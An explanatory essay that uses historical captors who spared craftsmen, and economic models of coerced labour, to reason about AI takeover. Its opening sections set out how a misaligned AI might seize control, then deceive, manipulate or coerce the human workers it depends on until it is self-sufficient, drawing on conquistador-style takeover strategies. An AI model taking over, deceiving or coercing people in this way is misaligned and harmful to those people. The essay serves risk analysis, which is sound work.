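# Conquerors who spared craftsmen and forced captured experts to work, as precedents for AI

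## What do captured craftsmen have to do with AI?

Conquerors have often kept people with useful skills while they killed, abandoned or ruled everyone else. In an early case, Nebuchadnezzar II of Babylon took Jerusalem in 597 BC after a revolt and carried off its king, Jehoiachin, along with the court, soldiers and artisans. In the biblical account (*2 Kings 24:11–16*, ESV), the captives numbered 10,000, including 1,000 craftsmen and metal workers, and only the poorest people stayed behind.

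The deportation figures are uncertain. Jeremiah 52:28, which the Bible reference site Knowing Jesus lists under *2 Kings 24:14*, gives 3,023 deportees. The Babylonians' own chronicle, translated at Livius as *ABC 5 (Jerusalem Chronicle)*, records the capture of the city and its king and the heavy tribute that followed, but does not mention craftsmen. Better evidence for the practice comes from clay tablets that archaeologists found in Nebuchadnezzar's palace. In *Judeans in Babylonia*, Alstola (2017) studied the tablets that list oil rations, one of which dates from 591 BC. The lists include Jehoiachin and his five sons, as well as carpenters from Ionia and from the Mediterranean ports of Arwad and Byblos. The Judeans listed include courtiers and a gardener, but Alstola identifies none of them as a smith.

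Nebuchadnezzar probably wanted to weaken Judah as well as use the captives' labour. The biblical writer calls them fit for war, and according to Ezekiel 17:14 the aim was to leave the kingdom too weak to rise again. A city without smiths has trouble rearming. Captors may therefore take craftsmen partly to deny them to an enemy, so the capture alone doesn't show how badly the captor needed them.

From the Mongol conquests to the Allied victory of 1945, captors have repeatedly kept the people they found useful and killed, left or ruled the rest. Some people who worry about AI cite this pattern when they ask what a hostile AI would do with humanity if it took control while it still needed human labour.

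### What AI systems need from people

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. These draw electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, an annual industry poll, lists limited power and falling grid reliability among operators' main difficulties, and more than half of the respondents have trouble finding qualified staff.

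The chips also fail often. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, or about one every three days. It also cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days at Meta, on up to 16,384 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. Software now handles many of these failures without human help, because many faults need only a reset or a restart. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 chips where automation cut the average wait before a job resumed from two and a half hours to under ten minutes. But repairing the broken machines still depended mainly on the schedules of outside servicing firms.

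An AI in an unattended data centre would have months or a few years before its hardware ran down, assuming the power stayed on. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, reports that IBM saw failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. At those rates, a cluster would lose between a fifth and almost half of its capacity in a year if every failure were permanent. Some faults are not permanent, so this overstates the decay, but it gives a rough scale.

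Replacing chips is harder than repairing them. The research project AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU at five to seven years and notes that only a few firms, in different parts of the world, can carry out each step of making one. Much of what their engineers know is tacit knowledge, which they use in practice but nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this know-how, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

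### The argument from dependence

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied in an essay, cross-posted as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" is transformative AI). The essay argues that an AI that killed everyone at once in anything like present-day society would soon lose its power supply and spare parts, and would stop working.

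That would stop being true once AI systems could look after themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems with enough machines and infrastructure to survive and keep multiplying if all humans were gone. The definition requires physical means as well as ability, so an AI that knew how to run a power station would not meet it if people did the maintenance and no robots were ready to take over.

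With that definition in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. AI systems need electricity, working chips and repairs, and today people provide them.
2. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. If those goals lie far in the future, it has to keep running in order to reach them.
3. If it killed everyone before AI systems were self-sufficient, its hardware would fail and it would never reach them.
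4. Until then, it has a reason to keep alive the people whose work it depends on.
5. Those people may refuse to work for a hostile AI, so it would have to pay, deceive or force them. If it used force, it would be in the position of a captor with skilled captives.
6. Once AI systems are self-sufficient, the reason in step 4 is gone.

The AI Impacts essay defends the third step. Cotra's views support the fifth. She thinks AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. She also finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and hold it firmly while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

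Step 4 covers only workers in certain trades and the people who keep them fed and healthy, not all of humanity. Other reasons could outweigh the one it gives, and it does not address how well the AI would treat anyone. The argument also depends on the assumption in step 2 about distant goals, as AI Impacts concedes. It would not apply to an AI that did not care about its own future, though such an AI would also have less cause to seize power. One reader of the essay worried about a system like this, strong enough to wreck the grid and the internet but too short-sighted to see that it would need people to repair them.

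Another reader objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would surely have made itself independent of humans first. AI Impacts had already considered a similar argument and replied that an AI could not be confident of running a chip industry or a power grid until it had tried, and that people would notice it trying far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. This reply is somewhat persuasive if the attack is sudden and secret, but much less so if companies voluntarily hand over factories and power stations because automation is profitable, as Cotra expects.

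The essay also considers whether an AI might enslave or persuade people with the right skills until it learned those skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this is possible but hard, because there are many such people, spread around the world. Past captors faced a similar problem, and Nebuchadnezzar dealt with it by marching craftsmen to Babylon. An AI could not move copper mines and power lines to a single city, so it would need workers at each site.

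Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone in the course of using up the Earth's resources than to keep people alive. They say so on the If Anyone Builds It page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book. Someone could accept steps 1 to 6 of the dependence argument and still expect this outcome, because those steps concern the time before AI systems are self-sufficient. The main disagreement is over how long that time would last and whether people could make any use of it.

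### Conquest as evidence

Writers on AI risk already draw on the history of conquest, though mostly to ask whether an AI could take over at all. In the best-known attempt, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He argued against a simple model of takeover in which an AI that starts out in one laboratory must become stronger than the rest of the world combined, and so would need almost godlike intelligence or weapons.

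The three conquerors arrived with small forces and a moderate lead in technology, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought their own countrymen along the way. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described how they took over. In his view, takeover is largely diplomacy, in which the newcomer persuades people to obey him rather than his rivals, defeats those rivals one at a time, and brings the allies he gains from each victory into the next fight. He concluded that an AI with somewhat better technology and somewhat more cunning than its opponents might take over in a similar way.

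Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was not a historian, that he had not looked into the cases in detail, and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI, even if it is suggestive. When readers objected that smallpox and other diseases explained much of the conquerors' success in the Americas, he restricted his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the restriction after reading three histories of the conquests, pointing out that disease had not helped Afonso. A follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, lists what he expected further reading to show, with a confidence level for each prediction. He gave only 20 percent to a ranking of the technologies that mattered most to Cortés, with steel armour first and guns last.

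His choice of cases is the more serious problem. Kokotajlo said in the talk that he already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, guessed that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching online. When someone in the audience asked about would-be conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo supposed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world.

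This hardly matters for his main purpose. One real counterexample, however the researcher found it, refutes the claim that a small force *cannot* conquer a large empire without an overwhelming advantage. A case can also show how something happened, which is often the most useful part. But nobody can work out the odds of success from three successes without knowing how many others tried.

Cases of spared craftsmen show that captors sometimes kept skilled enemies alive for their work, and how they did it, but they are poor evidence of how often this happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that captors spared half of the skilled groups they captured, and that chroniclers recorded nine in ten of the groups spared but only one in ten of those killed. A historian who counted the surviving records would conclude that captors spared 90 percent of skilled groups. The bias could just as easily run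 the other way, since chroniclers also took an interest in massacres. In Babylon the distortion is easy to see because palace scribes listed the people the palace fed, so a smith who died on the road from Jerusalem would never appear in their lists.

Even a perfect count would cover only human captors, who had human needs and human reasons for mercy. Only a mechanism could carry over to an AI, and only if the conditions that made it work are present again.

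### Four questions for each case

To compare captors as different as a Mongol khan and the Soviet secret police, it helps to put the same questions to each.

*Whom did the captor select?* The choice suggests what the captor thought it lacked, and shows whom usefulness did not protect. Nebuchadnezzar took the elite and the soldiers from Jerusalem as well as the artisans, so skill was only one of his reasons for choosing captives.

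*How did the captor make them work?* Coerced labour is work obtained by force or the threat of force, whether or not the worker is also paid. Effort-intensive tasks, such as hauling ore, depend mainly on exertion and are easy to check. Care-intensive tasks, such as weaving brocade or designing an engine, depend on attention and judgement, and their quality is hard to check. Supervision cost is what the captor spends on watching workers and checking whether they did the job well. A worker's outside option is what they could get by leaving or refusing, and coercion works by making it worse. Alstola doubts that the Babylonians locked up their foreign craftsmen, because prison would have made them less productive. In his account, officials controlled them through the ration lists instead, and a deportee who ran away faced a very long journey home with no money.

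*How long did the captor need them?* A captor tends to need captives for longer when their knowledge is tacit, because apprentices have to learn it from someone who has it. A hostile AI would need people until it became self-sufficient. Forecasts of when that would happen range from a few years from now to never.

The second book of Kings does not record what happened to the thousand craftsmen and metal workers after they arrived in Babylon. It ends with Jehoiachin, who leaves prison in the thirty-seventh year of his exile and eats at the Babylonian king's table for the rest of his life.

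## When does force get good work out of people?

Force can make people work hard, but it is much worse at making them work carefully. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) builds an economic model of slavery on this difference. The model explains why one owner might whip his miners and pay his jewellers, and suggests how a captor would treat captives with valuable skills.

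### Fear, attention and ill will

Fenoaltea places tasks on a range from effort-intensive to care-intensive. A task is more effort-intensive the more extra care it takes to make up for a given loss of exertion. An ore carrier who slackens moves fewer baskets, and extra care can hardly make up for that. A weaver who works slowly but makes fewer mistakes may produce cloth worth just as much.

Pain and the fear of it affect effort and care differently. Fenoaltea draws on psychological research about arousal, meaning how alert or agitated a person is. Fear and anger raise arousal, which helps with physical work but, past a certain point, harms work that needs thought. He quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky's claim that no more than 20 to 25 percent of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, despite their training. Historians have since challenged figures of this kind, and battle is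 an extreme case. The claim that frightened people make more mistakes at delicate work is much less controversial.

Pain also makes workers resent whoever inflicts it. A resentful ore carrier can do little harm beyond slacking, which a guard will notice, but if a vine-dresser is resentful, he can cut a vine in the wrong place and the owner may not find out until the harvest. So an owner who relies on the whip has to spend more on supervision, especially if the worker handles valuable things that are easy to spoil. Rewards cost money and may produce less effort, but they leave the worker calm and give him a reason to want the work to go well.

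Fenoaltea therefore expected owners to use pain and close supervision in effort-intensive tasks, and ordinary rewards in care-intensive ones. Mining fits this well. Ancient mine operators relied heavily on slaves and convicts and treated them terribly. At Potosí, the silver mine in the Andes, unfree workers carried and ground the ore while free pick-men cut it. Galley slaves are a less clear example. Fenoaltea notes that the best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers. States choosing between free and enslaved crews also had to consider whether they wanted the rowers to fight.

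His comparison of farms is more informative because the slaves worked in the same industry but grew different crops. He calculated that in the American South in 1860, each slave's careless work could damage about $200 worth of property, such as tools, animals and buildings, which was a quarter of an average slave's price. On a Roman vineyard, planting cost about 2,000 sesterces per iugerum (a quarter of a hectare), roughly the price of an ordinary slave. One slave could tend five iugera, so the vines in his care had cost about five times his own price.

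Columella, a Roman writer on farming, disapproved of chain gangs, wanted overseers who could manage men without cruelty, and told owners to let slaves rest in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill. Fenoaltea suggests that owners may have done better to hire outside gangs for heavy digging, because driving their own slaves through it would have damaged the goodwill they needed later in the vineyard. But Columella was giving advice, and many owners may have ignored it. Fenoaltea accepts that Roman estates treated their lowest labourers relatively harshly.

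### Freedom as a reward

Manumission, the freeing of slaves, is about the largest reward an owner can offer, so it should be more common where owners rely on rewards. American owners freed about 0.06 percent of slaves a year in the 1850s. For Rome, Fenoaltea used the historian Tenney Frank's estimate of 16,000 manumissions a year between 81 and 49 BC, which Frank based on the yield of a tax on manumissions. In a slave population of 3 to 4 million, that is 0.4 to 0.5 percent a year, or seven to nine times the American rate. Slaves in towns were also more likely to be freed than slaves in the fields, in places as far apart as Greece, Han China and Latin America.

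This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. The Roman figure depends on a guess about who paid the tax. Barzel (1977) points out in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* that American states often discouraged manumission by law, and that large communities of free black people would have made it easier for slaves to escape. Such laws would have kept the American rate low whatever crop the slaves grew. Town slaves could also earn cash more easily, so more of them could afford to buy their freedom.

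Fenoaltea did find one good piece of evidence by following up an apparent counterexample. The economist John Moes had cited two planters who let their slaves buy their freedom. Fenoaltea traced the reports and concluded that both were almost certainly about one man, John McDonogh, who ran a brickyard and a building firm and whose slaves were excellent craftsmen. McDonogh was also probably not trying to maximise his profit, since he once turned down $5,000 for a man who could buy his own freedom for $600.

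Fenoaltea's handling of a second exception is less convincing. In the Chocó region of Colombia, owners freed enslaved gold miners at a high rate, which seems to contradict the theory. He replies that these miners washed gold out of gravel, which he says takes care more than effort. He may be right, since a careless worker can easily lose gold dust. But a fair test has to classify the task before looking at how the workers were treated. Otherwise a historian can call a task care-intensive because its workers were treated well, and no case can count against the theory.

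Scheidel (2005) compares slavery in classical Greece and Roman Italy with slavery in other societies, and treats the kind of work as only one of several conditions for large-scale slavery, along with the incentives on offer and the society's values. For example, a captor might whip weavers because his court expects it, even if they make less cloth as a result.

### What it costs to watch people

Barzel's account of slavery centres on the cost of supervising slaves, which he calls policing cost. He first supposes that this cost is zero. The owner would then know how much work each slave could do and how much food he needed to do it, and would take everything he produced beyond that. The slave could still buy his freedom with borrowed money, but he would have to work exactly as hard as before to repay the loan.

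Real owners can't see everything, so slaves keep something for themselves, such as rest or pay. In some occupations, supervision costs so much that the owner gains more by selling the slave his freedom. Barzel cites a case, recorded by the American travel writer Frederick Law Olmsted, of a clever man who belonged to a dead owner's estate. The executor thought he should earn $150 a year when hired out, but he brought in $18, and his medical bills came to $45. The executor then offered him his freedom for about $400, which he soon paid by working extra hours in a tobacco factory and getting some help from his brother. He had been able to earn the money all along, but the estate couldn't make him do it.

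Owners could reduce the cost of supervision by checking the finished work instead of watching the worker. On many plantations each slave had a daily quota, and the strongest could stop when they finished it, sometimes by two in the afternoon. Owners usually set the same quota for everyone in a class of workers, although people's strength varied. Barzel thinks they did this deliberately, because fitting each quota to the person would have given every slave a reason to look weak. Slower workers suffered as a result, and some may have died of exhaustion trying to keep up.

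Watching people work was often less effective. Olmsted saw women burning the weeds off a rice field. Each woman normally had a set piece of ground, but after heavy rain the planter had them work by the day under a driver, who walked among them. They burned the ground well enough, but the planter said they had covered no more than a quarter of the usual area. The wet ground probably explains some of the shortfall. On another plantation, the workers at one end of the line stopped whenever the overseer rode to the other end.

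Checking the output works only if someone can judge its quality. Any foreman can see whether a field has burned, but judging a bolt of brocade takes an inspector who knows weaving. In Barzel's account, the threat of the whip is enough to make people perform whenever the owner can check the result, but in Fenoaltea's, fear would spoil some of the cloth however good the inspector was.

Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Information* (2013) concentrates on jobs where the worker knows more than the master. A slave trading for his master in a distant port knows whether a deal went badly because he was lazy or because the market was bad, but his master doesn't. In Dari-Mattiacci's model, masters offer rewards in such jobs and free the slaves who do well. He finds that slaves in these jobs had better chances of manumission, both in Rome and in the Atlantic world. This finding also fits Fenoaltea's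 theory, because jobs that need care are usually also hard to check. The best test would be a job that needs great care but leaves a result that anyone can measure. Masters would have less reason to offer rewards there if Dari-Mattiacci is right, but as much reason as ever if Fenoaltea is.

Owners also have to stop captives from running away or rebelling, and how hard this is depends on who the captives are as well as on the job. *Choice of slavery institutions in Ancient Greece* (2023) compares the slaves whom Athenians bought and sold with the helots, who farmed their own homeland for Spartan masters and suffered harsh treatment. It attributes the differences between the two systems to the risk of flight or revolt, the cost of guards, and soil fertility, which affected how much the harvest depended on careful work.

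### Making refusal worse

Besides making people work harder at a job they already have, the captor needs force to make them take the job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, put this second use of force at the centre of their model. It is a version of the principal–agent model, in which one person (the principal) wants work from another (the agent) but can't directly see how hard the agent tries.

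The employer first chooses an amount of "guns", *g*, meaning anything that makes leaving worse, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or courts that favor him. Each additional unit costs more than the last. He then offers the worker a contract. A worker who refuses gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the value of the outside option before any coercion. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level *a* between 0 and 1, and the burden of that effort, *c*(*a*), rises more and more steeply. The effort level is also the probability that the work succeeds and gives the employer something to sell. If the work fails, he gets nothing.

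The worker will accept only if the contract is at least as good as refusing. This is the participation constraint:

expected pay − expected punishment − *c*(*a*) ≥ *ū* − *g*

An employer who wants to keep costs down pays only for success and punishes only failure. He also gives the worker no more than the constraint requires. The payment for success, *w*, then works out as follows, where *c*′(*a*) is the cost to the worker of a little more effort:

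*w* = *ū* − *g* + *c*(*a*) + (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*)

The payment has to match what the worker would get by refusing, compensate for the effort, and include enough extra to make trying hard worthwhile. Each additional unit of guns (*g*) lowers the payment by one unit.

Effort and coercion rise together because coercion lowers what the employer pays for success, and a worker who puts in more effort succeeds more often. If a unit of guns cuts that payment by 1, it saves the employer 0.9 on average when the worker succeeds nine times in ten, but only 0.2 when he succeeds twice in ten. An employer who wants a lot of effort therefore buys more guns. Cheaper guns also make it more profitable to demand a lot of effort.

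In the model, an employer uses less coercion when his workers have a better outside option. Suppose a city opens its gates to runaways, so that *ū* rises. The employer must now pay more for each success, so he settles for less effort. With fewer successes to pay for, guns save him less money, and he buys fewer of them. If a worker has nowhere to go, the employer demands more effort and uses more coercion to get it. The worker ends up with exactly *ū* − *g*, so losing a good outside option hurts him both because *ū* falls and because *g* rises.

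It follows that a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, who has less to gain from coercion. It also follows that workers under heavy coercion may still earn fairly good money, because the employer wants a lot of effort and pays when it succeeds. A chronicle that records a captive's generous salary is therefore weak evidence that he was well off, unless it also records what would have happened if he had refused the job.

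Economists have long disagreed about whether scarce labour leads to more coercion or less. Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that it leads to more, because each worker is worth more to a landowner. Historians of the Black Death argued the opposite, since serfs who survived the plague could leave for better terms elsewhere and lords had to coerce them less. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also raises the wages they could earn elsewhere, which discourages it. Coercion increases if the effect on the price is larger.

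They suggest that this is why serfdom declined in western Europe after the plague but grew in eastern Europe when population fell there later. The east had few strong cities to run to, and western buyers wanted its grain. The explanation is plausible, although they constructed it to fit two outcomes already known. If a captor controls every place a worker could run to, only the first effect remains, and scarcity makes things worse for the remaining workers.

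The model also offers a different explanation of Fenoaltea's pattern. If a worker learns a skill that only his current employer can use, the employer gains more from coercing him. Coerced workers therefore avoid such skills, prefer ones they could use elsewhere, and may even sabotage the employer's equipment. Care-intensive work that depends on specialised training would then go badly under force, even if fear had no effect on attention. This matters more for apprentices than for a master craftsman, who already has the skill and can only hide it.

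Almost all of these results depend on the employer being unable to dictate effort. If he could see exactly how hard people worked and order them to do more, neither their outside options nor the price of the product would affect how much coercion he used. The model also assumes that employers don't compete for the worker at the start, which is reasonable for captives.

### Keeping people who are hard to replace

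*Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira, 2021) predicts that slaves will do both simple and complex tasks, whereas Fenoaltea's account alone might lead one to expect captors to leave care-intensive work to free people. Owning a slave has two advantages over hiring a worker. The owner can use physical punishment, which is a cheap way to get effort in simple tasks, where effort is easy to see. The slave also can't quit, which matters most in complex tasks because both sides have invested in training that is lost when the worker leaves. Competition for slaves pushes up their price, so employers hire free workers for tasks of middling complexity.

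An earlier version of the argument is a chapter of *Coercion and integration* (2017), the doctoral thesis of the second author, Vala Elias Pimentel de Oliveira. The thesis reports, based partly on the Brazilian census of 1872, that slaves did cluster in the simplest and the most complex tasks. *Turnover cost and the distribution of slave labor in Anglo-America* supports the second advantage on its own. In the eighteenth-century British Empire and the American South, slaves worked mainly in domestic service and in rural businesses such as farms and ironworks. Employers there lost a lot when a worker left, because they had to search for a replacement and do without one in the meantime. In places without slavery, the same kinds of employers used indentures, delayed pay and other methods to keep workers.

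Much of the disagreement with Fenoaltea disappears once we separate whether to let a worker leave from how to get good work out of him. Slaves were common in ironworks, for example, as the turnover argument implies. Yet Fenoaltea, citing a history of slavery in Maryland and Virginia, notes that ironmasters, unlike mine owners, seem to have preferred bonus payments to the whip. An owner could keep a worker from leaving and still pay him for good work, and a captor with a rare expert might well hold him captive and pay him generously.

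The theories conflict over manumission. If freedom is the best reward for careful work, owners should free skilled slaves sooner than others, and slavery should gradually disappear from skilled trades. If owners value skilled slaves mainly because they can't quit, they should free them last. To decide between the theories, a historian would need records that follow individuals and give their trade, how long they trained, when they became free and whether they then left. Simple counts of manumissions aren't enough, because owners often freed household slaves on condition that they kept serving, which rewarded the slaves without depriving the owners of their work.

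A census is even less help, since it shows only where slaves worked on one date, not how their owners treated them or how many had already earned their freedom. A sudden change in how easy it was to replace people would better distinguish the turnover argument from Fenoaltea's model. If many free goldsmiths moved to a town, the turnover argument implies that owners would soon keep fewer enslaved goldsmiths but about as many enslaved porters. Fenoaltea's model gives no reason to expect fewer enslaved goldsmiths, because the work would need as much care as before.

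### An invented example

Suppose a captor holds one ore carrier and one weaver, and can use either the whip or a reward on each. The numbers are invented and are in coins per month. Both captives get the same food, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the last two columns, supervision costs a quarter of what it costs in the earlier columns.

| Captive and method | Value of the work | Reward | Costly supervision | Left for the captor | Cheap supervision | Left for the captor |
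|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore carrier, whip | 20 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 19 |
| Ore carrier, reward | 18 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Weaver, whip | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| Weaver, reward | 60 | 15 | 4 | 41 | 1 | 44 |

The captor whips the ore carrier in both cases. A guard can easily count baskets, and the reward costs more than the extra supervision.

He rewards the weaver when supervision is costly. Someone who understands weaving has to stand at the loom all day to prevent sabotage, which costs 20, and fear still ruins cloth worth 10. Even if fear did no damage, force would leave him with 40 (60 minus 20), while the reward leaves him with 41.

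Once supervision is cheap, whipping the weaver leaves the captor with 45 coins, one more than paying her would. An AI that could watch every worker at almost no cost would be in this position. But the result now depends on how much fear lowers the value of her work. If the whipped weaver's cloth were worth 45 coins instead of 50, the captor would be left with 40 and would go back to paying her. Even if supervision were free, he would pay her whenever fear lowered the cloth's value by more than the 15 coins that the reward costs.

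Cheap supervision therefore removes some of the weaver's protection, because she can no longer get away with slacking or spoiling the cloth on purpose. It doesn't prevent the mistakes she makes out of fear, and watching her more closely might cause more of them. We might be able to learn from history how much of the harm done by force is deliberate and how much is due to fear.

### What to look for in the cases

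These theories are mostly about owners who wanted to profit from slaves they could buy and sell. Captors often also had other aims, such as revenge, prestige and weakening an enemy. The theories still make several predictions that we can test against the historical cases.

1. A captor will treat people differently according to their task. Labourers who dig and haul should get guards and beatings, while craftsmen get pay, better food or rank. If weavers produced fine brocade for years under the whip, that would count against Fenoaltea.
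2. Captors who do use force for care-intensive work will need supervisors who understand it, or will get poor results. If they go on needing good work, they should start to offer rewards, as the Soviet Union did even in its prison camps.
3. Captives who are hard to replace will be well paid and closely confined at the same time. If captors regularly let such people go home while they still needed them, the turnover argument would be in trouble.
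4. Captives whom nobody else can reach or employ will get worse terms than those with somewhere to run. An expert whom two rival powers want should do best of all.
5. When skilled people become scarce, those who remain will face more coercion if they have nowhere to go, and may face less if they do.
6. Captives will hide what they can do, and will be slow to learn skills that only the captor can use. This one is hard to test, because a captive who hid a skill successfully would appear in the records as an ordinary labourer.

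## Whom did the Mongols spare, and what became of them?

When the Mongols took a city, they often drove the whole population outside the walls and picked out the craftsmen before killing, enslaving or releasing everyone else. The best-known cases date from 1219 to 1221, when Genghis Khan destroyed the empire of the Khwarazm-Shah, a Muslim ruler whose lands included much of Central Asia, Iran and Afghanistan.

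The fullest account of these sieges comes from Ata-Malik Juvayni, a Persian official who worked for the Mongols and was still writing in about 1260. He had not seen the conquest. His grandfather had been with the shah when the shah fled the Mongols, so the family had served both sides.

### Sorting a city

At Fanakat, a town on the Syr Darya river, the garrison asked for mercy after three days of fighting. The Mongols separated the soldiers from the townspeople and killed all the soldiers. They set the craftsmen and the keepers of hunting animals to work. They took the young men from the rest for the *hashar*, a levy of forced labourers that the army used in its next siege.

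They did the same on a much larger scale at Samarkand in March 1220. The city's judge and leading clerics negotiated a surrender after a few days. The Mongols levelled the walls, then marched the people out in groups of a hundred. The clerics and everyone under their protection, more than 50,000 people, could stay at home, but the Mongols killed anyone else they found hiding. They then stormed the citadel and captured more than 30,000 Turkish soldiers. The Mongols shaved the front of the soldiers' heads in the Mongol style to calm them, and killed them that night.

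The Mongols then counted the survivors. Genghis Khan chose 30,000 for their craftsmanship and divided them among his sons and relatives. He took the same number of young men for the levy. The others paid a ransom of 200,000 dinars and went home.

Gurganj, the capital of Khwarazm, kept fighting street by street. When it fell, the Mongols set aside more than 100,000 craftsmen and enslaved the children and young women. They divided the remaining men among the troops, and each soldier had to execute 24 of them.

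Merv surrendered early in 1221 to Tolui, a son of Genghis Khan. Tolui's men kept 400 craftsmen and some children, and killed everyone else. At Nishapur that April they again kept 400 craftsmen, although Tolui's orders were to leave not even the cats and dogs alive. The defenders had killed a son-in-law of Genghis Khan a few months before, and the dead man's widow came into the city with her escort to kill the remaining survivors.

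| City | Craftsmen kept, according to Juvayni | People killed, according to Juvayni |
|---|---|---|
| Samarkand | 30,000 | More than 30,000 soldiers, and people found hiding |
| Gurganj | More than 100,000 | 24 for each Mongol soldier, with no total |
| Merv | 400 | More than 1.3 million |
| Nishapur | 400 | Everyone else, with no total |

If these figures were right, the Mongols would have killed about 3,250 people at Merv for every craftsman they kept.

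### How far to trust the numbers

Historians don't believe the death tolls. Baku Research Institute's *Long Live Mongol Iranzamin*, which draws on a 2014 work by the historian George Lane, says that the cities could not have housed so many people and that armies of the time lacked the means to destroy whole cities. It adds that Juvayni wanted to justify Mongol rule to Muslim readers, which gave him a motive to exaggerate what happened to those who resisted.

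The reported death toll is even higher for Herat, in the west of modern Afghanistan. Its local chronicler wrote that the Mongols killed 1.6 million people there in 1222 and left about a hundred alive in the city and the countryside. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Herat iii. History, Medieval Period* accepts that the region suffered terribly but treats the totals with caution. Other medieval figures, such as a count of 444,000 households and a claim that the city could arm 190,000 men, imply a population of about 2 million, but they come from the same sort of source.

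Juvayni's own account gives further reason to doubt the death tolls. He says that a cleric and a few companions counted the dead of Merv in thirteen days and nights, leaving out the bodies in cellars and villages. To reach 1.3 million, they would have had to count more than one body a second without stopping. Soon afterwards, in his account, the Mongols came back and killed another 100,000 people there. He explains that strangers had flocked to the city for its wealth, but it is hard to believe that so many came so quickly to a place where everyone had just died. The total he heard for Gurganj was so high that even he refused to write it down.

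The numbers of craftsmen look doubtful too. He gives 30,000 each for the craftsmen, the levy and the dead soldiers at Samarkand, and 400 for the craftsmen at both Merv and Nishapur. He probably meant "a great many" and "a few". He had some access to official documents, since he cites a Mongol decree that named the commanders killed at Samarkand, but he doesn't say he saw a list of craftsmen.

The practice is much better attested than the numbers. John of Plano Carpini, a papal envoy who visited the Mongols in the 1240s, wrote independently that they asked captured townspeople which of them were craftsmen, kept those, and killed the others except any they wanted as slaves. Juvayni also reports that descendants of the Nishapur craftsmen were living in Turkestan in his own day, a claim that his readers in Mongol service could have checked.

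### Why some cities lost almost everyone

The gap between 30,000 craftsmen and 400 is probably real, even if both numbers are wrong. How hard a city resisted doesn't explain the gap. The people of Gurganj trapped and killed 3,000 Mongols at a bridge inside the city, yet the Mongols kept more craftsmen there than anywhere else. Merv gave up after about a day of serious fighting.

Revenge explains more, since the Mongols had grievances against both Nishapur and Merv. Genghis Khan's son-in-law had died at Nishapur, and soldiers at Merv had paraded some sixty Mongol prisoners through the streets before killing them.

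When the Mongols feared a revolt behind their lines, they were apparently willing to kill skilled workers they could have used. The leading men of Balkh, one of the four great cities of Khurasan (north-eastern Iran and the lands next to it), came out with presents and submitted. But the shah's son Jalal ad-Din was still fighting in the area, and Juvayni says that the Mongols could not rely on promises of submission, least of all in Khurasan. They killed the whole population of Balkh, and Juvayni mentions no exception for craftsmen.

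Once people knew that the Mongols spared craftsmen, they had good reason to claim a trade. The Chinese scholar Liu Yin recorded an old man's memory of Baozhou, in north China, where the Mongols massacred the population in 1213 and spared only craftsmen. The man had pretended to be a craftsman, as had many others. When someone wanted to test their skills properly, another person there answered that anybody who could hold a saw was a craftsman. Captives may hide their skills if they expect only harder work, but those at Baozhou had a much stronger reason to exaggerate them. Some of Juvayni's 30,000 may have been no more skilled than the neighbours who went into the levy, and the number the Mongols kept depended partly on how strict the selectors chose to be.

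### The siege levies

The Mongols also used young men without a trade, but only for a short time. At Khojend, an enemy commander held a fortress on an island in the Syr Darya, out of range of bows and catapults. The Mongols brought up 50,000 men from towns they had already taken, along with 20,000 of their own troops. The captives carried stones on foot for three parasangs, about 17 kilometres, and Mongol horsemen dropped the stones into the river. There was one Mongol officer for every hundred captives.

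Other work was more dangerous. At Gurganj the levy filled in the moat and then dug at the foot of the walls, with the defenders above them. *Encounters Among Enemies* (Biran 2015) lists "arrow fodder" among the Mongols' uses for captives, along with labour and expertise. At Merv the Mongols also made levies kill, dividing the townspeople among them and the soldiers for execution. The men from nearby Sarakhs, whose judge Merv's side had killed, were particularly cruel to their fellow Muslims.

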